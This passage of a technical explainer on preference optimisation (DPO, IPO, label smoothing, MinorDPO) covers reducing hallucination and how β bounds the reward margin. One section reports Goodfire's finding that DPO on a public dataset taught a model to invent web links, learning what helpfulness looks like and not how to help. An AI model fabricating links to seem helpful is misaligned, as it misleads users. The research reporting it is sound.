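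These 2023 results come from small models tested on the same kinds of question they were trained on. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later applied the Wikipedia-scored method to Llama 3.1 8B, training it on other factual questions and testing it on biographies. The share of correct claims rose from 30.3 to 38.0 per cent. The two studies asked about different people, so their percentages are not comparable, but the gain was much smaller when the test questions differed from the training questions.

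### Facts that the model does not know

Using more accurate preferred responses in DPO can make a model hallucinate more. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this with Llama 2 7B on biographies. Giving the model relevant documents to read raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They used the responses written with documents as the preferred ones and the model's unaided responses as the dispreferred ones. After DPO on these pairs, the model's score without documents fell from 35.7 to 23.5, and its errors per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. When both responses came from the unaided model and were ranked by FActScore, DPO raised the score from 37.9 to 41.6.

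The labels were mostly right in both experiments. But the documents supplied dates and titles that the model could not recall on its own. Training can make the model more likely to state a precise date without teaching it the correct date.

Gu and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using a program that marks each sentence of a response as correct or hallucinated. When only the preferred responses came from prompts that included a reference document, training lowered the share of correct sentences from 49 to 39 per cent, and the model wrote 2,224 sentences on the 177 test questions instead of 937. Training raised the share to 78 per cent when both responses were sampled from the model under the same prompt, and to 59 per cent when both came from a different model, InternLM2 7B.

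Lin and colleagues blame the unfamiliar facts, while Gu and colleagues suspect the difference between the two prompts. Adding a document changes both, so neither experiment can separate the two explanations. The InternLM2 result somewhat supports the second, since text from another model did no harm when it appeared on both sides of a pair. If one side always comes from a better-informed writer, the margin can grow because the model imitates that writer's style.

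The full FLAME method, which Lin and colleagues tested on Llama 2 70B, keeps unfamiliar facts out of both supervised finetuning and DPO. The finetuned model separates prompts that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that do not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual prompts, supervised finetuning uses the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones. For DPO, the model writes four responses to each factual prompt, and a checker with access to documents picks the most and least accurate as a pair. The team discards pairs whose responses differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, then mixes the rest with ordinary preference pairs.

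Compared with the standard procedure, FLAME raised the biography score from 42.3 to 47.9. Incorrect facts fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per response, and correct ones rose from 24.6 to 25.9. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to general prompts 51.2 per cent of the time, so the model was no less helpful. Most of the biography gain came from the supervised stage, after which the score was 49.5. The DPO stage then added more errors than correct facts and lowered the score slightly. On two broader sets of factual prompts, however, DPO raised the score by 7.3 and 4.7 points.

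Sorting the prompts mainly protected helpfulness. In a comparison that started from ordinary supervised finetuning, building factual pairs for every prompt raised the biography score slightly, from 45.0 to 46.8, but lowered the win rate on general prompts from 51.7 to 46.8 per cent. The biography score barely changed when the team replaced the best-and-worst pairs with all pairs whose accuracy differed by at least 0.2, which increased the dataset from 3,315 to 5,126 pairs.

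### Preferring an admission of ignorance

A model that does not know an answer can decline to respond instead of hallucinating. Tian and colleagues point out that ordinary pretraining discourages this. A model that answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born would almost never be wrong, but it would have a very high loss on real text, which rarely contains that reply. A preference pair can reverse the incentive by ranking "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

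In this invented example, the preferred response is "I don't know" and the dispreferred one is "Sydney". The margin on such a pair does not involve the correct answer.

| Response | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The log-ratio gap is $\log 50 + \log 2 = 4.6$ nats, far more than the 0.81 nats in the earlier case where the model switched from Sydney to Canberra. The model now gives both the wrong answer and the right answer half as often.

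Whether abstaining is an improvement depends on what the model knew. A developer can estimate this by sampling many answers to each question, then prefer abstention only on questions the model usually gets wrong. The dataset also needs pairs in which a correct answer beats "I don't know". Otherwise, nothing in the data discourages the model from abstaining on questions it could answer.

Models can also abstain in part, by leaving out details. According to Lin and colleagues, Kang and colleagues (2024) see factuality training as teaching a model to abstain or say less when a question is unfamiliar. FLAME had a similar effect without any explicit "I don't know" pairs. When asked for a biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the FLAME model wrote a fairly short response, while the standard model wrote a detailed one with many errors. For a better-known actor, Ji Sung, both gave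 detailed and mostly correct answers. The percentage of correct claims can rise because a model has learned to say less or because it recalls facts better, so the counts of correct and incorrect claims matter too.

### True and false sentences in the same response

The best of several sampled biographies may well have eight true sentences and two false ones. If it becomes the preferred response, DPO raises the probability of the false sentences along with the true ones, and lowers the probability of any true sentences in the dispreferred response. This happens because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its sentences, and the gradient weight is the same for all of them.

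Suppose each response has three sentences, whose log-ratios after some training are as follows.

| | True sentences | False sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | +1.0, +0.5 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Dispreferred response | −0.6 | −0.2, −0.4 | −1.2 |

The log-ratio gap is 3.5 nats. Of this, 0.8 nats come from making a false sentence more likely and 0.6 from making a true one less likely, so 40 per cent of the gap comes from changes in the wrong direction.

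Gu and colleagues remove those terms. Their annotation model marks each sentence as true or false, and their method, Mask-DPO, keeps only the true sentences of the preferred response and the false sentences of the dispreferred one. If $\rho_\theta(s)$ is the log-ratio of a sentence given the text before it, the margin becomes

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \beta\left[\sum_{\text{true } s \text{ in } y_w} \rho_\theta(s) \;-\; \sum_{\text{false } s \text{ in } y_l} \rho_\theta(s)\right],$$

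and the loss is $-\log \sigma(m_{\text{mask}})$ as before. In the example, the masked gap is $1.5 - (-0.6) = 2.1$ nats. Masking stops the loss from rewarding the false sentence in the preferred response but does not penalise it. The masked margin also covers only part of each response, so its values are not comparable with ordinary reward margins.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics, as well as on biographies.

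| Training | Test questions, by the annotation model | Test questions, by FActScore | Biographies, by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| DPO, pairs chosen with FActScore | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO, pairs chosen with the annotation model | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

The headline gain, from 49.2 to 77.5 per cent, was measured with the same annotation model that labelled the training sentences. FActScore ranks the four models in the same order but shows much smaller differences. With FActScore, masking added about 2 points to ordinary DPO rather than 9.

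Training with Mask-DPO also reduced the number of facts in the model's biographies. Correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2 per response, and incorrect ones from 31.6 to 15.2. DPO with FActScore pairs kept 15.9 correct facts but left 24.0 incorrect ones. Mask-DPO is the better choice for reducing errors, but someone who wants as many correct facts as possible might not choose it.

The number of topics in the training data mattered more than the number of questions on each. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0 per cent, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0. The test topics were all new, so the model cannot have improved just by memorising the training answers. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on one topic also separates related topics that the model tends to confuse. Training on the topics closest to the test set, as measured by Llama's representations,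 gave 73.4 per cent, against 68.9 for the most distant ones. This is modest evidence for their explanation, and the model could also have improved on new topics by learning a general habit of leaving out doubtful details.

### Pairs that differ by an edit

Another way to avoid the mixed signal is to make the two responses identical except for the error. A developer can easily produce many such pairs by asking a language model to insert false details into correct responses. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, uses 180,000 pairs whose dispreferred responses come partly from errors that a language model inserted and partly from prompts that weaken the image information.

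An inserted error may be one that the model would never make. Suppose the dispreferred answer to the question about Australia is Reykjavik, and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.0001. If training cuts this to 0.000001 and leaves everything else almost unchanged, the log-ratio gap is 4.6 nats and the reward margin at β = 0.1 is 0.46. This is more than five times the margin in the case where the model switched from Sydney to Canberra, yet the model still answers Sydney with a probability of 0.60. The margin on synthetic pairs measures progress against the errors in the dataset, so it is informative only if those errors resemble the model's own.

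Correcting the model's own errors avoids this problem. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with a model that describes images. People read its responses and rewrote only the parts that the image contradicted, such as the time on a clock. The original became the dispreferred response and the corrected version the preferred one. The 1,400 responses averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections. About 41 per cent of the corrections concerned objects, 20 per cent positions and 17 per cent numbers.

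Because most of each response stays the same, accidental differences in wording and style largely disappear. The corrected words are only a small part of the text, however, so Yu and colleagues gave them more weight. They replaced each response's log-probability with a weighted average,

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged tokens}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected tokens}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

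where $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. In a response of 80 tokens with 4 corrected, $\gamma = 5$ would raise the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 5 to 21 per cent. Dividing by $N$ also stops longer responses from having larger totals.

The share of image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 50.5 to 12.2 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent for a rival model trained on 10,000 human preference labels. When people checked for hallucinations of every kind, the share of responses with at least one fell less, from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent. Not all of the improvement came from the pairs, because the team also finetuned the model on human-labelled questions about images and stopped cropping training images, because cropping can remove objects that the text mentions. Edits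 make the label much clearer, but training on nearly identical pairs can make the correct response less likely.

Some newer methods use token labels without any pairs. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) start from texts with inserted errors and train a model to classify each token as correct or corrupted. They add a small classifier to an intermediate layer and train it together with a small set of extra weights. After training, they discard the classifier and keep the extra weights, and the model generates text as usual. The method aims to reduce hallucination, but it has no preferred response, no reference model in its loss and no reward margin.

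The team tested the method on summaries from 11 datasets that were not in the training data. They used an automatic checker to score how well the source document supports each sentence.

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Token-level variant of DPO | 0.806 | 0.854 | 0.789 |
| Token classification | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

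DPO on synthetic errors did no better here than imitating the correct summaries. A token-level version of DPO scored below both on all three models, though only slightly on Llama. The comparison may be unfair to DPO, because its learning rate was 100 to 200 times lower than that of the classification method. There is also reason for caution about the Qwen result, because Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B improved on its starting point even with randomly assigned token labels. Random labels did substantially worse than real ones on the other two models.

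Reinforcement learning can also use fine-grained labels. In *BALTO* (2026), a language model checks the factual claims in each sampled response against a document, and the method converts the results into separate rewards for faithful, hallucinated and neutral tokens. Unlike a fixed set of pairs, the sampled responses change as the model being trained changes, so the labels cover its current errors.

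### Errors in the labels

All of these methods depend on a checker, whose random and systematic errors affect the margin differently. Suppose a checker picks the wrong response at random in 10 per cent of otherwise similar pairs. The margin that fits these pairs best is then $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$, because a larger one would add more loss on the mislabelled pairs than it removed on the others. Random errors therefore weaken the preference for correct responses but do not reverse it. If the checker always accepts the same misconception, however, the labels are consistent, so the margin grows as the model learns to prefer the falsehood, and the training log would look normal.

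A consistent error can also be harmless, since only the order of the two scores matters. Tian and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, and got better pairs when they did this with a simple comparison of words than with GPT-3.5. In one experiment, the model trained on the word-comparison pairs was 84.0 per cent accurate on biographies, and the model trained on the GPT-3.5 pairs was 79.4 per cent accurate. They suspect that the word comparison errs in the same direction every time, so its errors largely cancel between two responses, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions.

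More detailed checking doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues tried to leave out sentences that contain no facts, such as "Of course", before scoring a response. The biography score fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the model that identified those sentences made too many mistakes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces random errors by having the same model check each response several times, but this cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

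### Length, style and invented links

The margin can grow because of any property that is more common in preferred responses than in dispreferred ones. In long responses, small changes across many tokens can add up. If training raises the log-probability of each of 100 formatting tokens in the preferred response by 0.02 nats, the log-ratio gap grows by 2 nats, more than twice the gap from switching Sydney to Canberra.

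Training on ordinary preference pairs can make responses less accurate. In the FLAME experiments, DPO on pairs chosen for instruction-following made responses to general prompts 64 per cent longer, and biographies gained 3.5 correct facts each and 8.2 incorrect ones. Training on factual pairs can make answers less conversational. GPT-4 judged the answers of Tian and colleagues' factuality-trained Llama 1 model less conversational than the original's in 31 of 40 cases. One precaution is to pair responses of similar length. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how CLIP-DPO, a method for image descriptions, does this.

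Developers who use public preference datasets inherit any differences between the preferred and rejected responses in them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire looked for such differences in Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs behind the Olmo 3 models. The researchers passed the pairs through a model that had not yet been trained with DPO. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find features that were more common in preferred responses. Finally, they grouped similar prompts to see where each difference was strongest.

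To test the predictions, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data. The differences across the whole dataset predicted the changes in the model's responses well, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these groups each made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 260 pairs.

One group consisted of requests for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model answered these requests with many more web links, and the researchers inspected the links and found that almost all of the addresses were invented. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work, concludes that the model had learned what helpfulness looks like instead of how to help. A growing reward margin on these pairs would have looked like progress despite the invented links. However, the researchers counted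 links without checking every address, and they did not estimate how many false claims the dataset contains overall.

The source of the pairs may have contributed, since Dolci's preferred responses came from a much larger model than its dispreferred ones. Even an uncommon pattern can have a large effect. When Bhalla and colleagues added references to goblins to the responses for 5 per cent of the prompts in both the supervised and the preference data, the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions.

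The researchers also tried to prevent the invented links, for example by removing the responsible pairs or subtracting a score for the unwanted feature from the reward. The best method reduced the number of invented links by a statistically significant amount, but the model still invented more than it had before DPO.

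## What β does to the margin and when it stops limiting it

β sets how large a change in the model's probabilities a given reward margin represents, whatever the training pairs make that margin measure. In the derivation of DPO, β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and developers usually treat it as the setting that does this. It can fail to keep the policy close when one response in each pair is always preferred, and pairs of correct and hallucinated answers come close to that condition.

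### Three roles for one coefficient

In the reinforcement learning objective, β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. The DPO loss has no KL term, and β instead converts the log-ratio gap into the reward margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates this role from that of a second coefficient, which scales the margin for stronger preferences. In ordinary DPO, β also multiplies the gradient, so it affects the size of each training step.

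Even the link between β and the KL penalty depends on a convention, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains. Suppose labellers choose between two responses with probability $\sigma\big((r_1 - r_2)/s\big)$, where a larger $s$ means noisier choices. If $\lambda$ is the price of KL divergence, the coefficient in the DPO loss is

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

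The usual derivation sets the noise scale $s$ to 1, so a β of 0.1 means a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1. But a coefficient of 0.5 with a noise scale of 5 gives the same β, and no amount of preference data would let us distinguish the two cases.

In the derivation, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A predicted preference of 0.9 needs a reward margin of 2.2 whatever β is, and a larger β produces that margin with a smaller change in the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the opposite, that a large β requires a large margin and moves the policy aggressively, while a small β keeps it near the reference model. This description fits only the early steps of training, when a larger β gives a larger gradient.

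### The gap that a predicted preference requires

To predict that the preferred response wins with probability $p$, the policy needs a log-ratio gap of

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is the logarithm of the odds multiplier that Chen and colleagues derived. The table gives the gap at $p = 0.9$ for three values of β, that gap spread evenly over 200 tokens, and the factor by which the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one must increase.

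| β | Gap (nats) | Gap per token over 200 tokens | Factor by which the odds increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 | 0.22 | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.11 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.022 | 81 |

For two biographies of 200 tokens each, 22 nats is a modest change. Making each token of the correct biography about 6 per cent more probable and each token of the hallucinated one about 5 per cent less probable would produce it.

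For a one-word answer, 22 nats is enormous. In case A, where Canberra started at 0.30 and Sydney at 0.60, it makes Canberra 1.7 billion times as likely as Sydney. At β = 0.5, the same predicted preference requires Canberra to be only about 40 times as likely.

Suppose training has raised the probability of Canberra to 0.98 and cut that of Sydney to 0.01. For most purposes the model has learned the answer. The gap is 5.3 nats, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.53 and the predicted preference is only 0.63. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.37, so the loss still pushes the two answers apart at about three quarters of its initial strength. At β = 0.5 the predicted preference would be 0.93 and the weight 0.07. A value of β that suits long responses may therefore be much too small to stop training at a sensible point on short ones. The same applies to long responses that differ by a single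 edited word, if most of the gap comes from that word.

The loss depends only on the product of β and the gap, so the loss alone does not show how far the policy has moved. A loss of 0.105 corresponds to a gap of 44 nats at β = 0.05 and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5. Kruzhilov therefore warns against choosing β by comparing the losses of different runs.

### How hard the loss pushes

The gradient with respect to the gap shows how strongly the loss pushes a pair's log-ratios apart. Its size is

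$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\right| = \beta\, \sigma(-\beta h).$$

Every pair begins with a gap of zero, where this equals $\beta/2$.

| Log-ratio gap (nats) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.000000001 |

A larger β makes the loss push harder at first but stop sooner. At the start, the push at β = 0.5 is five times as strong as at β = 0.1. The two pushes are equal at a gap of about 5 nats. By 40 nats, the push at β = 0.5 has practically vanished, while at β = 0.05 it is still about a quarter of its initial strength.

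Kruzhilov checked the starting value in a real model, Qwen3 4B, with plain gradient descent. The average size of the first gradient, divided by β, stayed constant to within about 2 per cent across a twentyfold range of β. So halving β without changing the learning rate also halves the first step.

Most developers would not see this effect, because they train with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Since β multiplies both the gradient and the average, it cancels almost completely. Adam also adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and this constant stops β from cancelling when β is very small. Kruzhilov estimated that, at the start of training, the update falls to half its size when β is about $10^{-5}$ for one model and $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$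 for another. This threshold fell as the gradients grew. Both values are far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the DPO loss by β, which leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the initial push one half whatever the value of β. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as dividing the learning rate by β in ordinary DPO. The learning rate then sets the speed of training, and β sets only the gap at which the push fades.

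### When one response always wins

The DPO loss has a finite best margin only if the dispreferred response sometimes wins. If labellers choose the correct answer with probability $p$, the margin that minimises the average loss is

$$m^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

a standard property of the logistic loss that Wills and colleagues restate for DPO. The best margin rises from 2.2 at $p = 0.9$ to 6.9 at $p = 0.999$, and at $p = 1$ it is infinite. Wills and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis of approximation error by assuming that every response has some chance of losing.

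Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that dividing an infinite margin by β gives an infinite gap, whatever the value of β. The best policy therefore gives the losing response a probability of zero, even if the developer chose a very large β to keep the policy near the reference model. The same would happen in reinforcement learning if the reward model assigned an infinite difference in reward, since no finite KL penalty could outweigh it.

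A small sample can create this problem even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of labellers would prefer one response and three of them vote, all three choose it about half the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which can't show any disagreement. The loss then treats a preference of 0.8 as certain.

The researchers illustrated the problem with a toy policy that chose among three actions, with one adjustable parameter for each. The dataset contained each possible pair once, and the first action beat both others. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on the first action at every value of β they tried, although the reference policy was uniform.

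According to Azar and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human feedback is less exposed in practice. Infinite rewards would fit such labels best, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the reward differences finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a related result for whole datasets. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can adjust each response separately, every pair's gap is infinite at the optimum for any β above zero. They argue that β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change the solution itself. They also showed that the gap becomes infinite when the probability of the dispreferred response falls to zero, even if the preferred response has almost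 no probability left.

### How far the argument applies to factual pairs

Factual pairs fit the assumptions of this argument better than questions of taste. People may disagree about which poem is better, but almost nobody who checks will prefer Sydney to Canberra as the capital of Australia. An automatic checker usually labels each pair once, and the loss treats even a mistaken label as certain. Fisch and colleagues add that a model with billions of parameters has far more degrees of freedom than a preference dataset has pairs.

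The problem remains even when a response appears in several pairs, if the labels follow one consistent ranking. In Tian and colleagues' data, a biography in the middle of the ranking wins some comparisons and loses others, but spreading the rewards for biographies of the same person further apart, without changing their order, still lowers the loss on every pair. The three actions in Azar and colleagues' experiment also had a consistent order.

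The optimal gap is infinite, but a real run reaches only a finite one. In an idealised run where each step widens the gap in proportion to the gradient, progress slows sharply. If the first 22 nats take 1,000 steps at β = 0.1, the next 22 take about 7,300, and the 22 after that about 64,000. Developers often make only one to three passes over the data and lower the learning rate towards zero, so training ends long before the gap becomes very large.

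Kruzhilov turns this into a rough formula. Suppose that training effectively stops on a pair once the gradient with respect to its gap falls below some threshold $\delta$. The gap at that point is

$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\delta} - 1\right).$$

With an illustrative threshold of 0.002, the formula gives 64 nats at β = 0.05, 39 at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 0.5. In this range, a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when one response is always preferred. But when β is so small that $\beta/2$ is already below the threshold, training barely starts, and Kruzhilov measured the same pattern in training runs.

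This limit is less dependable than a KL penalty because the threshold depends on the learning rate, gradient noise and training length. Training for longer therefore changes the limit even if β stays the same. Adam can weaken the limit further. If the gradients of all pairs shrink together, Adam scales the updates back up, and the slowdown then depends more on the learning-rate schedule. Azar and colleagues used Adam with a fixed learning rate in their toy runs, which may partly explain why a large β did not prevent the collapse.

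Shared parameters can also restore a finite optimum. If a checker mislabels one of ten similar pairs and the model cannot treat that pair differently, the best margin on all ten is the 2.2 calculated earlier for random labelling errors. The gap is then 2.2 divided by β, so β controls it again. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general rule, which replaces $p$ in the formula above with the probability of the recorded label, errors included.

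This protection lasts only until the model memorises the mislabelled pair as an exception. A large model may do so after repeated passes, and then all ten margins can grow. A finite optimum can also be a poor one. In the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, shared parameters led DPO to rank the responses in the wrong order even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

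For a single pass over a large and varied set of factual pairs, the infinite optimum is therefore a weak guide to the final policy. It matters more when developers train repeatedly on a small dataset with very consistent labels. In that case, early stopping causes much of the limit on the margin that they may attribute to β.

### IPO: aiming at a fixed gap

A developer can change the loss so that a finite gap minimises it, instead of relying on when training stops. Azar and colleagues traced the infinite gap to how DPO scores the probability that a response wins. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO maximises the average log-odds that the policy's responses win, minus a KL penalty. Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a response's probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

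Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself. The first improvement is then worth 0.009 and the second 0.41. Since no probability can exceed 1, the gain from winning is bounded and the KL penalty keeps its force. Azar and colleagues use $\tau$ for the penalty coefficient, and their loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \tau \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

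The optimal gap is $1/(2\tau)$, or 5 nats at τ = 0.1. The factor of two arises because each comparison counts in both orders. The target gap is $1/\tau$ in one order and zero in the other, so the optimum is halfway between them.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and labellers always choose the first. DPO's best policy gives the first response a probability of 1 for every β. IPO's best policy gives it a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, so the penalty coefficient τ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

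If the gap goes past the target, the squared loss increases and pushes it back, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If the loss were just the squared difference, its initial gradient would have size $1/\tau$, which is very large when τ is small. Azar and colleagues' version multiplies the squared difference by τ, so every run starts with a gradient of size 1.

Five nats is a more sensible target for a one-word answer than 22. It multiplies the odds by 148, so in case A, the first Canberra example, the odds go from 1 to 2 against the correct answer to 74 to 1 in its favour. But the target is the same for every pair, however wrong the reference model was. In case B the odds started at 1 to 90, and 5 nats brings them to only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the correct answer. With τ = 0.2 the target is 2.5 nats, and a policy that meets it exactly still favours Sydney by about 7 to 1.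 IPO prevents the policy from moving too far, but the same limit can leave it favouring a wrong answer that the reference model strongly favoured.

Wrong labels slightly lower IPO's target gap, from 5 nats to 4 if a checker mislabels 10 per cent of otherwise similar pairs. IPO sets a target only for the difference between the two log-ratios, so both responses can still become less probable.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a few actions, and left language models to future work. Fisch and colleagues compared it with DPO and with their own method, which trains a reward model on the preference data and fits the policy's reward margin for each pair to the difference between the reward model's scores. If every preferred response scores 1 and every dispreferred one 0, this becomes a form of IPO. In their summarisation experiments, the methods performed similarly on unbiased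 data, but their method did better than both DPO and IPO when they introduced a misleading link between a summary's length and its label. IPO's fixed target limits the size of the margin, but does not correct for misleading links in the data.

### Label smoothing: allowing for a wrong label

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss and treats every label as slightly uncertain. For DPO, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) credits the method to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. The developer chooses a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a label is wrong, and the loss becomes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss with the two responses exchanged:

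$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m).$$

The second term grows as the margin grows, so the sum has a finite minimum at

$$m^* = \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This margin is best when labellers choose the preferred response with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The loss behaves as if labellers sometimes disagreed, even when all the recorded labels agree.

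| Assumed error rate ε | Best reward margin | Gap at β = 0.1 (nats) | Gap at β = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 | 2.8 |

With any ε above zero, β sets the best gap again, but that gap can still be far too large for a short answer. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is 22 nats, which again makes Canberra 1.7 billion times as likely as Sydney. Matching IPO's 5 nats with the same smoothing would require a β of about 0.44. On long responses the same settings can be quite restrictive, since 22 nats over 200 tokens averages only 0.11 nats per token.

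The smoothed loss limits the margin more than the assumption about wrong labels requires. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, the probability of the recorded label under the model is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$. The negative logarithm of this probability keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it for a pair whose recorded label never varies. *Provably Robust DPO* shows that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on this negative logarithm, and the finite margin comes from minimising the bound instead of the exact expression.

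Smoothing can also account for the same label errors twice. If 10 per cent of the labels on similar pairs are wrong, the best margin without smoothing is already 2.2, and smoothing of 0.1 lowers it to 1.5. This gives a biased estimate to a developer who wants the margin to reflect the true preference, but one who mainly wants to prevent extreme changes may accept the bias. *Provably Robust DPO* also cites evidence from reward models, where another team got better results with the same loss than without it when labels were noisy.

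A checker that gives a probability for each label allows a different $\varepsilon$ for every pair. A confident judgment might get 0.01 and a doubtful one 0.3. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that the resulting policy may fit the labels accurately but give its highest probability to a response with low reward. It instead proposes multiplying the margin inside the loss by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the label is right. This factor is 0.9 for a label with 95 per cent confidence and 0.1 for one with 55 per cent, so doubtful pairs have less influence. However, unless $\hat p$ is exactly one half, a pair whose preferred response never changes still has no finite best margin.

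### MinorDPO: what β leaves unconstrained

Both IPO and label smoothing limit the difference between two log-ratios. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, argue that β provides a different limit in reinforcement learning, where it penalises the policy's distance from the reference model. In DPO, β affects only how the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and its effect depends on the learning rate. Log-ratios of +10 and −12 differ by 22 nats, as do −100 and −122, so the loss is the same even though the second policy has moved much further from the reference model. In Xie and colleagues' DPO runs, both log-ratios turned negative while the margin continued to grow.

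They attribute the instability to excessive pressure on the dispreferred response, and their method, MinorDPO, removes that pressure once the response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Minor}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \max\big(0,\, \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big).$$

When the dispreferred response is more probable than it was under the reference model, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Once that response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, the second term is zero, and the loss only raises the probability of the preferred response.

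The team trained Qwen1.5 7B Chat on pairs of very similar solutions to mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They tried β between 0.02 and 0.2 at two learning rates. DPO scored lowest throughout, and with the higher learning rate and a small β, the model it trained repeated tokens. MinorDPO scored highest at most settings and had the best score at each learning rate. These results support the diagnosis for near-identical pairs, but they come from one model and one kind of task. Xie and colleagues also warn that the weaker penalty could cause underfitting on other data.

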